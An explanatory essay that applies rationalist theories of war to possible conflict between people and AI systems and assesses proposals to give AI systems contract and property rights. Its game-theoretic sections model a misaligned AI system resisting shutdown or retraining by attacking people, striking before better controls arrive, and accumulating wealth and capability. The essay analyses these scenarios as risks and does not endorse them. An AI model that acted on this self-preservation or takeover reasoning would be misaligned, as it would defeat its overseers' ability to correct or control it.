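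Keppo and colleagues' results partly support limits on data sharing, since prices fell when one seller could not see the other's prices. But such limits do little when agents can read each other's prices on a public website. It may also be hard to decide which firm to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, for example, Gemini tended to pull prices up but earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek sellers that followed it.

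### Harm beyond high prices

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion more broadly, to include any undesired cooperation between AI agents. Such cooperation can harm third parties who never traded with the agents. For example, agents could share stolen passwords to break into another company's computers.

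## Why rational parties fight even when trade would pay

Breaking into a company's computers often costs the victim more than it earns the attacker. Both would be better off if the victim paid the attacker an amount between those two sums to leave the computers alone. War raises the same puzzle. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why leaders who know what they would lose by fighting don't agree beforehand on terms that both sides would prefer. His argument applies to any party that has goals and can compare payoffs, so it is also useful for thinking about AI systems.

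### The bargain that should prevent a fight

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100. A war would destroy 20% of its value, and each side has a 50% chance of winning what is left. Each expects 0.5 × 80, or 40, from fighting. Any peaceful split that gives both sides more than 40 is better for both than war, and the set of such splits is called the bargaining range. Here A's share can be anywhere between 40 and 60, so the range is 20 wide, the same amount that war would destroy.

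A stronger party can demand more, but there is still a range of deals that both sides prefer to war. If A has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 72 from war and B expects 8. Both do better than war if A's share is between 72 and 92, still a range of 20. Unequal strength explains how the parties divide the prize but not why they fight. Fearon made a similar point about the lack of a world government, which means nobody stops countries from using force but not that they gain from such a destructive option.

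Some disputes seem to leave no room for compromise, as when two princes claim one throne. Fearon accepted that this could in theory cause a war, but thought it rare, because the parties can usually pay each other or link the dispute to another issue. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that even if A and B cannot divide the territory, they could toss a coin for it. Each would expect 50 from the toss instead of 40 from war, because the toss gives the same odds and destroys nothing.

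After the toss, the loser has nothing but could still expect 40 by fighting. If nobody can make the loser accept the result, the agreement is worthless. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon identified one other main reason why rational parties fight, which is that each knows things about itself that the other does not.

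### Hidden strength and bluffing

Suppose B must decide how much of the territory to offer A without knowing how strong A is. A strong A would win 75% of the time and expects 60 from war. A weak A would win 50% of the time and expects 40.

If B offers 60, A will agree whether it is weak or strong, and B keeps 40. If B offers 40, a weak A will agree and B keeps 60, but a strong A would fight, and B would then expect only 20. If B thinks there is a 70% chance that A is weak, it expects 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20, or 48, from the low offer. That is more than the 40 it would keep by offering 60, so B makes the low offer and accepts a 30% chance of war.

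B cannot solve this by asking, because a weak A would also claim to be strong. Fearon proved that in bargaining of this kind, an announcement that requires no sacrifice leaves the risk of war unchanged, at least when the party making the demand does not choose it at random. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight because they knew Russia had reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight.

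Signals are easier to believe when they involve an expense or risk that a bluffer might avoid. A country that mobilises its army shows that it is willing to take risks. But mobilisation can itself start a war, even when it was meant to make war less likely.

A party may also have to keep its strength secret to use it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but if it had explained how it planned to win, Russia could have prepared for the attack. An AI system that planned to exploit a flaw in another party's software would face the same problem, because the other party could repair the flaw once it found out.

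Reputation helps strangers trade honestly, but it can also make fighting more attractive. A party that gives in once may invite demands from others who conclude it is weak. Fearon suggested that small groups sometimes fight wars they expect to lose to show they are hard to subdue.

Hidden information is a less convincing explanation for long wars, since fighting reveals how strong each side is. Powell cites Fearon's later count of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, of which 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After that long, the two sides usually understood each other's strength and resolve quite well, so something else must have kept them from settling.

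### The advantage of striking first

Suppose two sides dispute 100 units, war destroys 20 of them, and the winner takes the rest. If a surprise attack raises the attacker's chance of victory from 50% to 70%, either side can expect 0.7 × 80, or 56 units, by striking first. Both sides would need at least 56 to be content with peace, but there are only 100 units to share. An even split would give each side 50, which is better than the 40 each could expect from a war without surprise. But either side could expect 56 instead of 50 by breaking the agreement first.

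Peace is still possible when the advantage is smaller. If a surprise attack raises the chance of victory to 60%, each side needs at least 48, so A's share can be between 48 and 52. In this example, no split satisfies both sides once the first attacker's chance of winning exceeds 62.5%.

Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages alone cause many wars. European leaders in 1914 believed that attacking first brought large benefits, but they did not conclude that war was inevitable whatever the diplomats agreed. He thought it more likely that these advantages narrow the range and so make other problems harder to solve. If only shares between 48 and 52 are safe, for example, a small mistake about the other side's strength can lead to war.

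Attacking first may bring large advantages in software, because one attack can disable the systems the victim would need to respond. Backups that the attacker cannot reach would reduce that advantage and widen the range of stable agreements.

### When power is about to shift

An agreement that suits both sides today may fail because one of them will soon be stronger. Suppose the territory yields 100 in every round, and a war at any time would permanently destroy 20% of that income. A has a 50% chance of winning a war now and a 90% chance from the next round on.

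Once A is stronger, it can expect 72 per round from war, so it will accept no less. B will then get at most 28 per round. If B fights now, it expects 40 per round. B will therefore attack before the shift unless A can pay it enough in the meantime. The most A can pay is the whole 100 in the current round, so B prefers war if

40/(1 − δ) > 100 + 28δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 40 > 100 − 72δ, so B fights if δ is greater than 5/6 (about 0.83). The table shows B's expected payoffs in present value.

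| B's discount factor δ | War now | Most that B can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 200 | 212 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 352 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 632 |

Patience leads to war here, the opposite of its effect in repeated trade. A patient B starts a war because it cares about all the later rounds in which it will be weak, and one generous payment cannot make up for them.

Both sides would do better with a binding promise to split the income evenly forever. At a δ of 0.9, each would get 500, compared with 400 from war. A would gladly make that promise, but once its chance of victory reached 90%, it would gain by demanding more. War can follow even if neither side misunderstands the other. As Fearon pointed out, B fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack.

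A slower shift is easier to manage. Suppose A's chance of winning rises to 70% in the next round and reaches 90% only in the round after that. At a δ of 0.9, B can get up to 417 by waiting, compared with 400 from war, but only if it receives nearly everything in the first two rounds. Powell showed that bargaining breaks down when the amount a party could secure by fighting grows from one round to the next by more than peace would save. For very patient parties in this example, a jump of more than 25 percentage points in one round is enough to cause war.

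This matters for AI because capabilities can change quickly and in either direction. People who expect an AI system to become much stronger may want to shut it down while they still can. A misaligned system that expects better methods of control may want to act before they arrive. In a related argument, Salib and Goldstein claim that people could not credibly promise to keep honouring a right not to be shut down as AI systems became more capable.

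The rising party can sometimes prevent the war by giving up part of its new strength. In the European diplomacy that Fearon describes, countries that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make gains too. An AI system could similarly accept a limit on its computing power, but this would reassure others only if they could check that it complied.

### Payments that make the other side stronger

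Some payments shift the balance of power. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded several small islands from Finland. Stalin seems to have considered them necessary to defend Leningrad. The islands were worth little compared with a war, but the Finns feared that Stalin would use his stronger position to demand more.

Powell reports that Fearon later proved that such concessions need not lead to war, even though each makes the next demand harder to resist. If small concessions produce only small changes in power, the stronger side can take a little at a time, and the weaker side never does better by fighting. War becomes a danger when a single concession causes a large shift in power, as the loss of a mountain pass might. In Powell's version of the model, if war destroys 20% of the value at stake, fighting between very patient parties is certain only if the chance of victory jumps by at least 25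 percentage points.

This issue arises when AI systems are paid in computing time, which they could use to pursue harmless goals or to become more capable. Many small payments would be less likely to shift power suddenly than one very large payment. But Fearon's result also implies that the weaker side can lose almost everything through a series of concessions, each of which is still better for it than war.

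### Costs that peace does not remove

The bargaining range leaves out the cost of keeping the peace, and each side may have to spend heavily to deter the other. Suppose A and B split their 100 evenly and each spends 15 per round on defence, which leaves each with 35. If a war would settle the matter for good and leave the winner with no need for defences, each would expect 40 from fighting and prefer war. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Monitoring AI systems constantly could also be expensive, and cheaper monitoring would make peace more attractive.

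Those who decide whether to fight may also face different payoffs from the people they represent. In Powell's model, a victory helps the ruling faction stay in power. Suppose the ruling faction keeps 80% of a country's resources and its rivals get the rest. The faction has a 40% chance of staying in power under peace and a 90% chance after a victory.

In the original example, the country can get at most 60 peacefully, which is worth 60 × (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 26.4, to the ruling faction. A war is worth 40 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), or 29.6, to the faction, so it chooses war, although the country as a whole would be better off with peace.

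A firm's managers could fight a rival even when trade would be better for the firm, if defeating the rival would save their jobs. An AI agent could do the same if its principal rewards it for beating a competitor but does not penalize it for the damage. Peace between two firms may therefore depend on the incentives of whoever decides whether to fight.

### Why a decisive attack is different from a breach

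Repeated dealing deters parties from breaking a deal because the victim can respond, but a successful decisive attack leaves the victim unable to. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Neither can trust the other to keep the peace, however long they expect to live side by side.

The gunslingers have nothing to sell each other, however. An attacker that destroys a trading partner also loses the trade. Whether that loss is large enough to deter an attack depends on five quantities:

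- v is the attacker's gain from trade in each round.
- δ is its discount factor.
- p is the chance that the attack succeeds.
- W is the present worth of everything it would win.
- C is the cost of attacking, including what it expects to lose if the attack fails.

Peace is worth v/(1 − δ) today. An attack brings pW − C and ends trade whether it succeeds or fails. The party therefore keeps the peace if

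v/(1 − δ) ≥ pW − C

This condition must hold for each side separately. In the goods game, trade gives each party 3 per round instead of 1, so v is 2. The table shows how large the prize W must be to make an attack that costs 5 worthwhile.

| Chance that the attack succeeds | Prize needed at a δ of 0.9 | Prize needed at a δ of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 410 |
| 90% | 28 | 228 |
| 100% | 25 | 205 |

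These numbers make patience look like strong protection, but they hold the prize fixed. A conqueror usually gains something that produces income for years, such as land, factories or data centres. If the prize yields w in every round, then W = w/(1 − δ), and the condition becomes

v ≥ pw − C(1 − δ)

As δ approaches 1, the last term disappears, so a very patient party compares only its income from trade with its expected income from conquest. Suppose trade is still worth 2 per round, the prize would yield 3 per round, and the attack costs 5. With a 60% chance of success, conquest is worth 1.8 per round, and peace is better at any δ. With an 80% chance, conquest is worth 2.4 per round, and the party attacks if its δ is above 0.92. A less patient party would keep the peace because the cost comes immediately and the gains come later.

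Economic growth, like patience, can raise the value of both trade and conquest. Salib and Goldstein argue that the long-run returns from trade between people and AI systems would be astronomical. But if the whole economy grows, so does the value of what an attacker could seize. Growth favours peace only if it raises the gains from trade more than it raises the expected gains from conquest.

The gain from an attack therefore depends largely on whether the attacker could run what it seized as well as its victim did. A thief who seizes a warehouse gets everything in it, but one who seizes a machine may get very little if the theft drives out the only engineers who understand it. When an attack requires few resources and is almost certain to succeed, as in some conquests of much weaker peoples, the prospect of losing trade may be the only thing that restrains the attacker.

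Fear of attack also weakens the incentive for peace, because δ includes the chance that dealings end. Suppose a party with a δ of 0.99 comes to believe its partner has a 10% chance of destroying it in each round. Its δ falls to 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, and the value of future trade drops from 200 to about 18. A party that would not otherwise have attacked may now do so, and its partner, knowing this, has more reason to attack first.

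If the condition fails, the threatened party can try to raise v by offering better terms of trade. Because fighting destroys value, there are often terms that both sides would prefer to a fight. But the other side has to believe the offer, and the same commitment problems can make it fail.

### Does trade prevent war among people?

Salib and Goldstein suggest that the gains from trade may explain why economically interdependent countries are less likely to go to war. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether trade reduces conflict. In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that, from 1950 to 1985, pairs of countries that traded more relative to the size of their economies had fewer military disputes. But in *Economic Interdependence* (1996), Katherine Barbieri found that, from 1870 to 1938, pairs with close economic ties had more disputes.

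The two studies covered different periods and measured dependence differently. Barbieri divided a country's trade with one partner by its total trade, while Oneal and Russett divided it by the size of the country's economy. Suppose a country with an economy of 100 has total trade of 5, of which 4 is with its neighbour. Its dependence on the neighbour is 80% by Barbieri's measure but only 4% by Oneal and Russett's. Oneal and Russett's measure is closer to v in the condition for peace, since it reflects how much the country would lose if trade stopped.

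Neither kind of comparison can easily show what causes what. Companies avoid countries where they expect a war, and governments restrict trade with their enemies, so peace may produce trade instead of the other way round. Neighbours also trade more than distant countries do but have more to fight about, so distance could hide a real peaceful effect of trade.

Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996) argued that leaders' expectations of future trade matter more than past trade. A country that depends on imports has a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects them to continue, but may go to war if it expects to lose them. In 1941, the United States cut off most of Japan's oil supply, and Japan attacked a few months later. Copeland's argument fits the condition for peace, which counts only the value of future trade. A threat to end trade can therefore increase the danger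 of war if the other side believes that trade will end whatever it does.

#### Ports and riots in South Asia

Trade has often failed to protect minorities. The Chinese in Indonesia, South Asians in East Africa and Jews in Europe all traded widely with their neighbours and still suffered repeated attacks. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, Jha (2013) used the history of Hindus and Muslims in South Asian towns to study when trade does protect a minority.

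In Jha's model, a group that sells the same goods as its neighbours is in danger because an attacker can seize its property and get rid of a competitor. If the group supplies something its neighbours cannot make, steal or copy, driving it out leaves them worse off. But a small group with no competition can charge high prices and grow rich, which makes it a tempting target again. Lasting peace therefore also requires a way to share the gains.

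Muslim traders in medieval Indian ports met both conditions. The pilgrimage to Mecca supported a huge textile market to which Muslims had special access. A mob that stole a merchant's stock could not take over his connections to that market. Any Muslim could join the trade fairly easily, so the merchants competed with one another and local people got better prices.

Jha compared former medieval ports with otherwise similar towns. Between 1850 and 1950, the ports were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots and about 25 percentage points less likely to have any religious riot. From 1950 to 1995, they were still about half as prone to riots. The ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed than similar towns, so one would normally expect more violence there.

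To check whether traders had settled in places that were already tolerant, Jha looked at towns that became ports because the medieval coastline gave them a natural harbour, and found similar reductions in violence. Ports that later silted up also remained more peaceful, but modern overseas ports had no such reduction in violence. In medieval towns without a port, where Hindu and Muslim craftsmen were more likely to compete for the same patrons, a history of skilled crafts was associated with more violence.

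Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of overseas trade, the original reason for peace, long before the riots in these data. That dominance was gone by the early eighteenth century, so fear of losing the trade cannot have restrained anyone in 1900. Jha argues that the ports had developed customs and organisations that outlasted it, including charities that helped both communities and occupations in which each group supplied what the other needed. This supports the idea that trade can create lasting peace, but it is weaker evidence that the prospect of future profits prevents violence on its own. Rioters also seldom had the power to eliminate the other community, so the comparison is better evidence about predation than about decisive attacks.

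#### An experiment with Israeli voters

A randomised trial avoids the problem of reverse causation. For *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before Israel's March 2015 election. They randomly assigned 1,036 to receive Israeli or Palestinian shares, or a voucher to buy shares, worth about $50 or $100. A few vouchers were for funds from other countries in the region. Recipients could trade a tenth of their holdings each week for up to seven weeks. The other 309 voters received nothing to invest.

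| Vote in 2015 | Offered shares or vouchers | Not offered them |
|---|---|---|
| Parties that favoured peace talks | 30.9% | 24.8% |
| Parties sceptical of peace talks | 31.2% | 35.8% |

After adjusting for earlier votes and other characteristics, Jha and Shayo estimated that the offer raised support for parties favouring talks by about 6 percentage points and reduced support for the sceptical parties by 4.4. The reduction is less certain, because a difference at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if the offer had no effect. Jha and Shayo had also recruited extra centrist voters, who change parties more easily. When they reweighted the sample to match the previous election, they estimated a rise of 4.3 points and a fall of 5.1.

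Participants became more aware of the economic risks of conflict and expected peace to bring larger economic benefits. These two changes account for about 30% of the increase in support for peace initiatives. Participants do not seem to have voted to protect their own shares, since the effect was at least as strong among those who had to give up their holdings before election day. The effect on voting intentions was still present a year later.

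The trial measured votes rather than violence and included only one side of the conflict. Its participants did not trade with the other side as a buyer does with a seller, and Israeli shares changed votes about as much as Palestinian ones. The results suggest that people can underestimate the cost of conflict and change their minds when they think about it more. An AI system that already estimated those costs correctly would have no such mistake to correct, so any restraint would have to come from the costs themselves.

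## Would property and contract rights for AI systems make peace pay?

An AI system that the law treats as property has little to lose by fighting, because its owner can already take whatever it earns and delete it at will. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such a system the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that it would have something to lose.

### Conflict under present law

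The argument begins with the owner's incentives. A company whose AI system shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has reason to shut down or retrain the one it has. The system cannot pursue its own goals in its spare time or pay for its upkeep, because the company owns all its time and earnings. If it resists, the police and the courts will side with the company. A system that wants to keep pursuing its goals therefore has a motive to disable everyone who could stop it, which may mean people in general. The company gets a better product by replacing the system, but most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else.

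Salib and Goldstein consider systems that are too capable to control easily but not capable enough to win a fight without risk. They model people and such a system as two players who each choose whether to attack. The first number in each cell is the people's payoff and the second is the AI system's.

| | AI system attacks | AI system leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
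| **People leave it alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A side that attacks gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if its opponent is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if its opponent also attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each.

The figures are based on the assumptions that a successful attacker gains the resources its victim would have used, that striking is better than having to defend, and that fighting destroys value, especially when both sides attack. A lone attack destroys a sixth of the 6,000 that peace would bring. If it destroyed more than half, the attacker would get less than the 3,000 it would get from peace, and neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent. The prediction that conflict is the default therefore depends on how much a successful attack would destroy.

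Threatening the system with a fine or a criminal penalty would not change its choice, because it already expects to lose everything.

### Why a right not to be deleted is too weak

A negative right protects its holder from a particular kind of treatment. An AI system might have a right not to be deleted, for example, or given new goals. People who worry that AI systems could suffer often propose such rights. Salib and Goldstein think these rights alone would do little for human safety.

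A company that could not delete a system could still make it work almost entirely for the company's benefit, or give nearly all its computers to a successor. In the model, a system that obeys under these conditions gets 1,500 and people get 3,500.

| | AI system attacks | AI system obeys |
|---|---|---|
| **People exploit it** | 1,000, 1,000 | 3,500, 1,500 |
| **People leave it alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

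The only equilibrium is now for people to exploit the system and for the system to obey. The system gets 1,500 by obeying and would get 1,000 by attacking, while people get 3,500 by exploiting it and would get 3,000 by leaving it alone. But people are safe only while they exploit the system, because if they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking instead of 3,000 by keeping the peace.

Small changes to the payoffs can also remove this equilibrium. The system must get more than 1,000 or it will attack, and people must get more than 3,000 or they will stop exploiting it. Together they need more than 4,000, and the example has 5,000 to divide. Salib and Goldstein show that if a lone attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to satisfy both sides. The original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no negative right could solve it.

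The promise is also hard to believe. Everything a negative right gives the system is something people could otherwise have taken, so they will be tempted to withdraw the right later. A system that expects this has the same reason to attack as before.

### Small contracts instead of one treaty

A treaty between people and AI systems not to attack each other would not solve the problem. If either side broke it with a decisive attack, no court would be left to enforce it, and perhaps nobody would be left to sue. Courts can settle smaller disputes, such as one over a single vaccine or a batch of computing time, so Salib and Goldstein want people and AI systems to make a long series of small bargains instead.

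Contract law changes the payoffs of the goods game. Without it, a buyer who keeps both the goods and her money gets 5. If the seller can sue for the price of 3, the buyer is left with 2, and the seller also gets 2 after litigation costs.

| | Seller delivers | Seller does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Buyer does not pay** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Performing is now the best choice for each side whatever the other does, even in a single exchange.

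Salib and Goldstein then add the possibility of attack to this game. In every round, each side can trade or attack. A lone attacker gets a total of 5,000, its victim gets 0, and the game ends. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If both keep trading, each earns 3 per round, so after 1,667 rounds each has 5,001, more than a lone attacker gets. Contract law protects each sale, but the prospect of losing all later sales is what deters an attack.

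For this to work, the system must be able to keep what it earns, so it needs property rights. It also needs the right to sue those who damage it, because otherwise a customer could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted a bad deal. Salib and Goldstein cite early modern Portugal, where the Inquisition confiscated the assets of its victims, many of them wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese because they could not collect debts from someone the Inquisition had imprisoned.

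Corporations already have these private law rights, although they are not human and pursue goals of their own. The proposal depends only on whether AI systems respond to incentives, not on whether they are conscious.

Salib and Goldstein would not extend every human right to AI systems. They oppose giving an AI system the right to improve itself, which could suddenly shift the balance of power, or to make copies of itself without oversight. They also oppose broad privacy rights, because people who cannot tell how capable a system is are more likely to misjudge a conflict with it. They take no firm position on voting. A government elected only by people could tax away everything AI systems earn. But foreign companies cannot vote either, and countries seldom tax them this way because it would drive away useful trade.

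### How often the two sides would have to trade

The figure of 1,667 rounds ignores discounting. With a discount factor of δ, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. That exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994, so with a lower δ no number of rounds is enough.

Whether δ is high enough depends on how often the two sides trade. Suppose each side values a payoff a year away at 95% of the same payoff today and expects trade to continue. Monthly trades are then worth about 700 in total, far less than the payoff from an attack. A thousand trades a year are worth about 58,000, and their total exceeds the payoff from a lone attack after about 1,740 rounds. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting only increases the number of rounds needed before peace is the better choice. This holds for frequent trade, but with monthly trade the total from peace never reaches the payoff from an attack.

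In this example, peace starts to pay at 86 trades a year. The total yearly gain matters rather than the number of trades, since splitting one large trade into ten small ones would not make peace more valuable. At a discount rate of 5% a year, each side has to gain about 5% of what a lone attacker would win from trade every year. Salib and Goldstein call their figures schematic, so the model cannot be used to tell whether real trade would reach that level.

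The chance that dealings will end can matter more than impatience. If a system had a 50% chance of being replaced each year, even a thousand trades a year would be worth only about 4,000 to it, less than a lone attack. A right to sue over its destruction could help keep the peace by making the system's future more secure. A right not to be deleted is worth more to a system that can also trade, because on its own the right leaves the system with little to look forward to.

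### What an attacker keeps

In the model, an attacker's total is 5,000 no matter when it attacks, so a party that had already earned 4,998 from 1,666 trades would gain only 2 by attacking. This assumption of a fixed total is hard to justify. An AI system that had spent its computing time looking for prime numbers, for instance, would after the attack still have the primes it had found, along with the spoils.

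If attackers keep their earnings from past trade, those earnings cannot deter them from attacking. In every round, each party compares the 5,000 it would gain by attacking with the value of the trade still to come. Peace can still hold if trade is frequent and has no known end, because the remaining trade is worth more than 5,000. It fails if both sides know when their dealings will stop.

The appendix to Salib and Goldstein's article shows the difference clearly because its game has only three rounds. Each round of honest trade adds 4 to each side's payoff. If only one side attacks, it gets a total of 10, and if both attack, each gets 2.

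| | Attack replaces earlier earnings | Attacker keeps earlier earnings |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade for three rounds** | 12 | 12 |
| **Trade for two rounds, then attack alone** | 10 | 18 |

Under the original rule, each side earns the most by trading for all three rounds. If attackers keep their earnings, each side does best to attack in the third round, whatever the other does. In the second round, each side can then expect 6 from trading (4 from the trade and 2 from the fight that follows) and 10 from attacking immediately. The same comparison applies in the first round, so both sides attack at the start and get 2 each instead of 12.

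This does not refute the main argument, which assumes that neither side knows which round will be last. In an endless version of the appendix's game, peace can last if 4/(1 − δ) is at least 10, meaning δ is at least 0.6. But the appendix cannot show that three rounds are enough, because its result depends on attackers losing what they have earned.

Successful trade can also make an attack more tempting. Suppose the two sides trade a thousand times a year and save everything, and an attacker could seize the other's savings on top of the 5,000. After 18 years, the savings would be 54,000 and an attack would bring 59,000, slightly more than the 58,000 that future trade is worth. That point would come later if trade grew or war were more destructive, and the problem would disappear if an attacker could not use the savings. People could also be tempted to attack AI systems that have large savings.

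### How much trust peace requires

The combined game is an assurance game, so even if peace is worth more than 5,000, each side still has to believe that the other will keep the peace.

Let x be the value of lasting peace and q the chance that the other side is peaceful. Keeping the peace brings qx on average, because a party that is attacked while peaceful gets nothing. Attacking brings 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Peace is therefore the better choice if

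q ≥ 1,000/(x − 4,000)

After 1,667 undiscounted trades, x is 5,001, and each side needs to be 99.9% sure the other will keep the peace. After 2,000 trades, x is 6,000, and 50% is enough. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which each side discounts the future by 5% a year.

| Trades a year | Present value of peace | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 700 | Peace never pays |
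| 86 | 5,030 | 97% |
| 100 | 5,850 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 58,000 | 2% |

Salib and Goldstein argue that very valuable trade makes distrust much less dangerous. They expect the gains from peace to be so large that cooperation is the natural choice, but accept that the two sides may need help to coordinate if the gains are smaller or if either side is unsure of the other's payoffs. Both sides must expect to gain enough from peace to prefer it to attacking. A system that expects to earn 58,000 from peace may still attack if it thinks that people expect to earn only 4,000 and will therefore attack it.

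### Could the law supply that trust?

Salib and Goldstein think the law could help even if it did not change anyone's payoffs. Judges, police officers and company managers rarely use game theory to decide what to do, but they tend to follow the law and expect others to do the same. A statute that recognised AI systems' contracts would give humans and AI systems a focal point, an outcome that each side expects the other to choose because it stands out. It would also be evidence that people understood what they could gain from trade.

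Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. People could force such systems to work, so paying them instead would be a costly signal of peaceful intentions. In a footnote, they add that trade might be more profitable than force even with weak systems. In that case, granting rights early would not be a sacrifice, but it would still show that people gain from cooperation.

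AI systems should not get these rights until they can use them to their own advantage. Most American states let children cancel their contracts because children are likely to agree to foolish bargains, and AI systems can be just as easy to exploit. Salib and Goldstein cite a customer who talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order.

An early grant of rights shows how people treat AI systems that cannot hurt them, but a system deciding whether to attack needs to know how people will treat it once it can. Salib and Goldstein tell those who fear the rights would be impossible to take back that people would unite to override the rights if an AI system did something terrible. That may reassure people, but it conflicts with the reassurance the rights are meant to give AI systems, because a peaceful system would have reason to fear losing everything for what another system did. A rule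 that took rights only from the offender would be more reassuring, as long as people could tell the systems apart.

The same problem arises with emergency shutdown. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to experts who fear that AI rights would make an off-switch illegal. It argues that courts already balance one person's rights against another's, and that due process, the fair procedures required before the state takes something away, would still leave room for shutting a system down. Due process would make shutdown more predictable, but a system's incentive to stay peaceful would depend on the grounds for shutdown. If people could switch off a system only for breaking the law, it could protect itself by obeying the law. But if signs of misalignment or growing power were enough, a misaligned system could be shut down even if it kept every contract, and misaligned systems are the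 ones that the rights are meant to keep peaceful.

#### Whether humanity can act as one player

Salib and Goldstein treat people as a single player. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, an unfinished forum post, objects that the first highly capable AI systems will face particular laboratories, companies and governments, each with its own incentives. A promise by most people has limited value if one company can break it. A law works better than a promise here because it binds companies that would rather not cooperate, but a national law does not bind other countries.

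The post also examines whether existing trade would be enough to prevent an attack in a single encounter, using invented payoffs for two levels of dependence.

| Dependence between people and the AI system | Peace, each side | Lone attack by people | Lone attack by the AI system | Both attack, each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderate** | 3,500 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 500 |
| **Deep** | 4,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 500 |

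When dependence is moderate, people would prefer peace if they could expect it from the AI system, but the system does better by attacking, whether or not people attack. People foresee this and attack too. When dependence is deep, the system relies on people to maintain and expand its data centres, and peace becomes an equilibrium. The system will keep the peace if it is at least 33% sure that people will, and people will keep it if they are at least 20% sure that the system will.

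These figures leave out the value of later trade, so they understate the case for peace. But they also show why the average gain from trade can be misleading. A bargain that makes people depend on an AI system restrains the system only if the system also depends on people.

### The danger of AI wealth

The rights that give an AI system a reason to keep the peace also let it grow rich. It could spend its earnings on computing power and research to make itself more capable, or on weapons and political influence. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) argues against blanket bans on legal status for AI but lists this among the risks. It adds that one company could create huge numbers of digital persons by copying a system, which would be especially dangerous if each could vote.

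Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger if those rights let a system become so powerful that it neither feared a fight with people nor gained anything from trading with them. They think this risk is unlikely to outweigh the benefits. They argue that a system already strong enough to threaten people would attack if it had no rights, so at worst the rights postpone a fight. They also note that a capable system might gain resources without legal rights, by persuading people to help it or copying itself across the internet.

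But a later fight could be much worse. Suppose people would have a 50% chance of losing an early fight and would certainly lose a later one. If an early fight is certain without rights, granting them lowers the risk of defeat as long as the chance of a later fight is below 50%. If the chance of an early fight is only 20%, the risk of defeat without rights is 10%, so granting them helps only if the chance of a later fight is below 10%. The case for rights is therefore much weaker if people have a good chance of controlling or retraining AI systems without provoking an attack.

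#### Duties in return for rights

Salib and Goldstein would reduce the danger by attaching duties to the rights. They would prohibit AI systems from improving their own capabilities without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. The systems might also have to record how they used their computing power and give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how they behave. A system with property and customers has something to lose, so courts could deter violations by fining it or banning it from a line of business, as they might disqualify a dishonest lawyer.

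The penalties would have to reflect how much power a system gained from a violation, because the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. They would also have to account for undetected violations. If a forbidden upgrade is worth 100 to a system and regulators discover one upgrade in ten, the fine must be at least 1,000 to deter it. A system that owns less than that cannot pay the fine, and might be deterred only by the threat of losing its right to trade. The penalties stop working if the upgrade makes the system strong enough to ignore the courts, so regulators would have to discover the upgrade before then.

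Stronger property rights could make this supervision harder. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI system own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and that nobody be able to take these rights away. These rights would make the system's future more secure, but they could conflict with a duty to share its weights or a court order to retrain it. The paper also argues that AI systems would value this arrangement because it protects them from one another. If so, a system that destroyed the courts would lose that protection as well as its human customers. This gives it a further reason to keep the peace, unless AI systems could protect one another without human courts.

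### The law on AI personhood in late 2026

Legal personhood is the capacity to have rights and duties under the law. AI systems do not have it under current American law, as AI Frontiers notes. Several states have also barred it by statute, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's legislature passed a similar bill in April 2026, by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The governor signed it.

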